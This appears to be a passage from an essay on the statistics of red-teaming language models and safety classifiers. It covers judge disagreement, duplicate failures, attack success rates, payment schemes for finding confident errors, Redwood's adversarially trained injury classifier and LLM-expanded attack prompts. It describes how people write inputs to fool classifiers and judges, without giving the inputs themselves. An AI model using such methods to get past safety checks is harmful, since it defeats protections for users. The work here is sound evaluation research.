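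The assumption about judges is slightly optimistic. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attempts. Agreement on a five-point scale, including the writer's own rating, was only 0.32 by Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and also leaving out the writer raised it to 0.55. If 35% of attempts succeed and judges err independently, we would expect kappas of 0.49 and 0.55 from judges who are right 86% to 88% of the time. Some of the disagreement was probably about what counts as harm, which more ratings can't settle.

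### Many copies of one failure

The table counts every confirmed failure equally, even if it repeats one the requester already has. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers reused a template and changed only a couple of words. Workers earned more by finishing more conversations, so they had a financial reason to do this. About 15% of the workers produced 80% of the attempts, so their habits shape most of the data.

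Recognising the most common failure can be enough for a high F-score on a red-team collection, for example when 90 of its 100 real failures are copies of one easy failure and the other ten are all different.

| What the labeller returns | F1 | Distinct failures found |
|---|---|---|
| The 90 copies and nothing else | 0.95 | 1 |
| One copy and the ten others | 0.20 | 11 |

A developer who wants to fix the model would much prefer the second list. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is the usual measure, but it has the same weakness because a writer can raise it by repeating what worked before. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported success rates but only 11 measured the diversity of the attacks.

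Counting distinct failures is the most direct alternative, but someone has to decide when two failures are the same. A developer could reasonably group them by the fix they need. Finer groups give a higher count, so two teams can compare their counts only if they group failures the same way.

Coverage is the share of listed topics in which the requester has confirmed at least one failure. It is easier to calculate, but it misses anything not on the list. Ganguli and colleagues gave reviewers 20 topic tags, and they still often chose "Other". The researchers also found no attempts involving code, although the models had learned from it. A topic may have no confirmed failures because nobody tested it properly, so the requester should also report the number of attempts on each topic.

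Shannon entropy measures how evenly a collection is spread over different kinds of item. It equals −Σ share × log₂(share), and 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally common kinds. Suppose red-teaming finds 100 failures, of which 90 are copies of one failure and the other 10 are all different. Their entropy is 0.80 bits, equivalent to 1.7 kinds. Deleting 89 of the copies would raise this to 11 kinds without finding any new failures. Entropy is therefore a reasonable check on the balance of a training set but a poor measure of progress in finding failures.

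### What a label is worth when failures repeat

If only distinct failures count, a label is useful only if it might confirm a new kind of failure. A requester who still sees some benefit in further examples could value the first confirmed failure of a kind at 1, the second at 1/2, the third at 1/3 and so on. Suppose an unjudged attempt has a 60% chance of being a real failure, but nine failures of its kind are already confirmed. If the judge is always right, labelling it is worth 0.6 × 1/10 = 0.06. An attempt with only a 20% chance of being a failure, but of a kind with none confirmed yet, is worth 0.2 and should be labelled first.

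Near-copies also break the assumption that items are independent. Suppose ten unjudged attempts are rewordings of one request, each with a 30% chance of success, and they all succeed or fail together. A calculation that treats them as independent gives a 97% chance of at least one success, when the correct figure is 30%. One reliable judgement settles all ten, so the program should group similar attempts before it estimates the value of any label.

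Repetition affects writing as well. A standard estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, helps to show when a line of attack is yielding few new kinds of failure. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is roughly the share of failures so far that are the only ones of their kind. In the example, this is 10 out of 100, or 10%, if the writers carry on as before.

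Suppose attempts on a familiar topic succeed 35% of the time, but only 10% of the successes are new. Each attempt then finds 0.035 new failures on average. If attempts on an unfamiliar topic succeed only 10% of the time, but 80% of the successes are new, each finds 0.08 new failures on average, more than twice as many. Paying writers for every success would therefore encourage them to choose the familiar topic, where they would find fewer new failures.

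### Paying people to find confident errors

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, designed payments to avoid a similar problem. They wanted to find web pages that contained hate speech or adult content but that a classifier had confidently labelled harmless. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier correctly labels 95% of each class, checking pages at random finds about one missed hate-speech page per 20,000 checked.

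They instead asked workers on Mechanical Turk to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong, and had trusted judges check the submissions. The first version paid the same bonus for any error. Workers mostly sent harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged, because these were much easier to find. Others sent random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then set separate tasks for finding wrongly flagged pages and missed harmful pages, and made the bonus rise with the classifier's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents.

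In the final version, the classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted for hate speech, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly over its confidence scores. For adult content the figures were just over 25% and 16%. These are error rates per page, though, and a submitted page takes time to find as well as to judge. On these figures, asking for submissions finds more errors per hour only if finding a page takes less than twice as long as judging one for hate speech, or less than about 0.6 times as long for adult content.

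The better argument for the method is that it finds errors the classifier makes with high confidence. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was completely confident that the page was harmless. The errors in the comparison sample were mostly close to the classifier's cut-off, so a requester who sends only uncertain items for human review would have found most of them anyway.

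*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers more guidance. A program learns simple rules that approximate when the model is confident, and each worker gets one of these rules as a challenge. This could spread the search across different parts of the model's behaviour, so that workers don't all find the same weakness.

### Labels near a strict cut-off

The choice changes when almost no failure is acceptable. Ziegler and colleagues used Redwood's classifier to filter the output of a program that wrote the next sentence of a story. They rejected any text to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% probability of describing an injury. This removed about a quarter of harmless snippets, but readers judged the remaining text about as good as unfiltered text.

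An early description of the work, *Redwood Research's current project*, recommends labelling snippets that the classifier only just accepts. Suppose it accepts anything with less than a 1% probability of injury. If its probabilities are calibrated, a snippet at 0.9% is nine times as likely to be a mistake as one at 0.1%. The classifier already rejects snippets near 50%, so labelling them can't reveal injuries it wrongly accepts. This matches the earlier finding that a label is worth most near the cut-off. Labels near 50% might still teach the classifier more about injuries in general, but the post describes work in progress and has no results on this.

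At Redwood's final cut-off, even the most suspicious accepted snippets are rarely failures. The classifier without adversarial training had a cut-off of 0.174%, so if its scores were calibrated, a snippet just below the cut-off would have a 1 in 575 chance of containing an injury. At ten seconds per judgement, finding one failure among such snippets would take about an hour and a half. At the researchers' estimated failure rate of 0.003%, finding one by randomly checking accepted text would take about 93 hours. Contractors with the rewriting software needed 13 minutes to produce a failure, so writing is much faster than searching when failures are this rare.

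The failures people write may not be the ones that matter most. Ziegler and colleagues report that contractors tended to produce examples of borderline or ambiguous injuries, while the researchers found more blatant ones with the same software. It might have helped to pay more for severe failures, as Attenberg and colleagues did for confident errors.

### Asking for examples and expanding them

As in guided learning, a requester can also ask people to supply examples of a rare class. *Active Learning for Skewed Data Sets* (2020) cites earlier work on such "example-generated queries" for unbalanced classes. In *Can I see an Example?* (2022), a program learning to recognise objects' attributes and relations names a class, and a person supplies examples of it. The simplest version picks at random among the rare classes, so each gets some attention even if it would seldom appear in a random sample.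 For red-teaming, a requester could ask for attempts on the topics with the fewest confirmed failures.

People write prompts slowly, so *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to produce more prompts from human-written ones. Its method, Seed2Harvest, tests image generators. It starts with prompts from a public challenge that look innocent but led to unsafe images. Removing duplicates cut the collection from 6,105 prompts to 3,748, but there were still eight times as many about sexual content as about hate. The researchers therefore chose 250 prompts from each of four categories, taking them from as many writers as possible.

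For each of these 1,000 prompts, four language models wrote 20 variants under each of seven instructions, which the researchers had drawn from the human writers' notes. A program grouped each set of 20 by meaning and kept four dissimilar ones. The models refused some requests, which left 27,650 new prompts.

The number of places mentioned rose from 58 to 535. Entropy rose from 5.28 to 7.48 bits, equivalent to a rise from 39 equally common places to 179. But an increase was almost guaranteed, because the new collection is nearly 28 times as large and one of the seven instructions was to change the place. The increase therefore doesn't show that the method found more distinct failures. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to three collections and reports about 20 times the geographic and demographic coverage on average, with attacks about as effective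 as the human-written ones. That increase in coverage doesn't show that the method found more distinct failures either.

When a language model writes the attempts, almost all the work is in judging them. The prompts in the 2025 study produced more than 138,000 images. At ten seconds each, people would need over 380 hours to judge them once, so the study used three automatic classifiers. The average success rate was 0.31, 0.36 or 0.12, depending on the classifier. The one that gave 0.31 looks for nudity and can't recognise stereotypes, although a quarter of the original prompts concerned bias.

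### Automatic judges on the same outputs

Wan and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. They applied eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 responses from two language models, and one of the researchers labelled every response by hand. By those labels, 48 attempts had succeeded. Four of the judges compared with them as follows:

| Automatic judge | Successes missed | Responses wrongly added |
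|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

The success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% across all eight judges. Two judges disagreed about which of the two models was more vulnerable, while the human labels showed little difference between them. One person assigned those labels, so they are a reference point rather than the truth.

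The results also suggest that human judging would help where the eight judges disagreed. All eight agreed on 928 of the responses. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes, so a person who judged only those 112 responses would find at least 81% of the successes with 11% of the work. Someone would still need to check a random sample of the unanimous responses.

### Attack sets and ordinary use

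A red-team set can show that a failure is possible, but not how often the model fails in ordinary use. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates a quantity that depends on the attackers' goals, the criteria for success and the conditions of the attack. Ordinary users have different goals, so the quantity differs for them. The success rate also depends on the number of tries. A request that produces a harmful reply 1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 100 tries.

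Ziegler and colleagues' data contain an extreme example. A set of 100,033 ordinary snippets contained 2,447 injuries, and each version of the classifier missed two or three of them, or about 0.1%. Each version missed 100% of the injuries that contractors wrote to fool it, because the software accepted a snippet only if that version had let it through. Both figures are correct, but the second doesn't measure how often the classifier fails on ordinary stories.

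Pinterest's kind of reweighting can't correct this, because nobody knows how likely a contractor or an ordinary user is to write a particular sentence. Some failures in ordinary use may have no chance of appearing in the red-team set, as with the missing attempts about code. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, the requester needs a separate random sample of that use.

### Old error rates on new attacks

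Posterior probabilities have a similar problem, because the requester computes them from a prevalence and error rates learned from earlier items. In Redwood's test data, two raters disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary snippets but on 10.2% of adversarial ones. If raters err independently and equally often on both classes, this means their error rate was about 0.2% on ordinary snippets and 5.4% on adversarial ones. Prevalence also rose, from 2.4% in ordinary text to 84% in the final set of rewritten snippets.

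If a rater calls one of the rewritten snippets safe, the chance of an injury is still 23%, given the prevalence and error rate for the new attacks. A requester who used the figures from ordinary text would put the chance at about 1 in 20,000 and stop checking the snippets that most need a second judgement.

Automatic judges' error rates can change just as sharply from one target model to another. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the HarmBench classifier missed 5 of the 22 successful attacks against Llama-2 but 16 of the 26 against Llama-3, although the requests and the attack method were the same. It flagged 1.9% of Llama-3's responses. Correcting that figure with Rogan and Gladen's formula and the error rates from Llama-2 gives a success rate of 0.9%, compared with 5.0% from the human labels.

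Training a classifier against old attacks adds to the difficulty, because its score on those attacks can then overstate its safety against a determined new writer. Redwood's final classifier caught most of the attacks that contractors had written against earlier versions, but attacks written against the final version fooled the earlier versions nearly as often as they fooled the final one. For each new round of attacks, the requester should have a trusted labeller judge a fresh random sample, and use it to re-estimate both the prevalence and the judges' error rates. Until then, it is safer to use the old posteriors to rank attempts for review than to treat them as probabilities.
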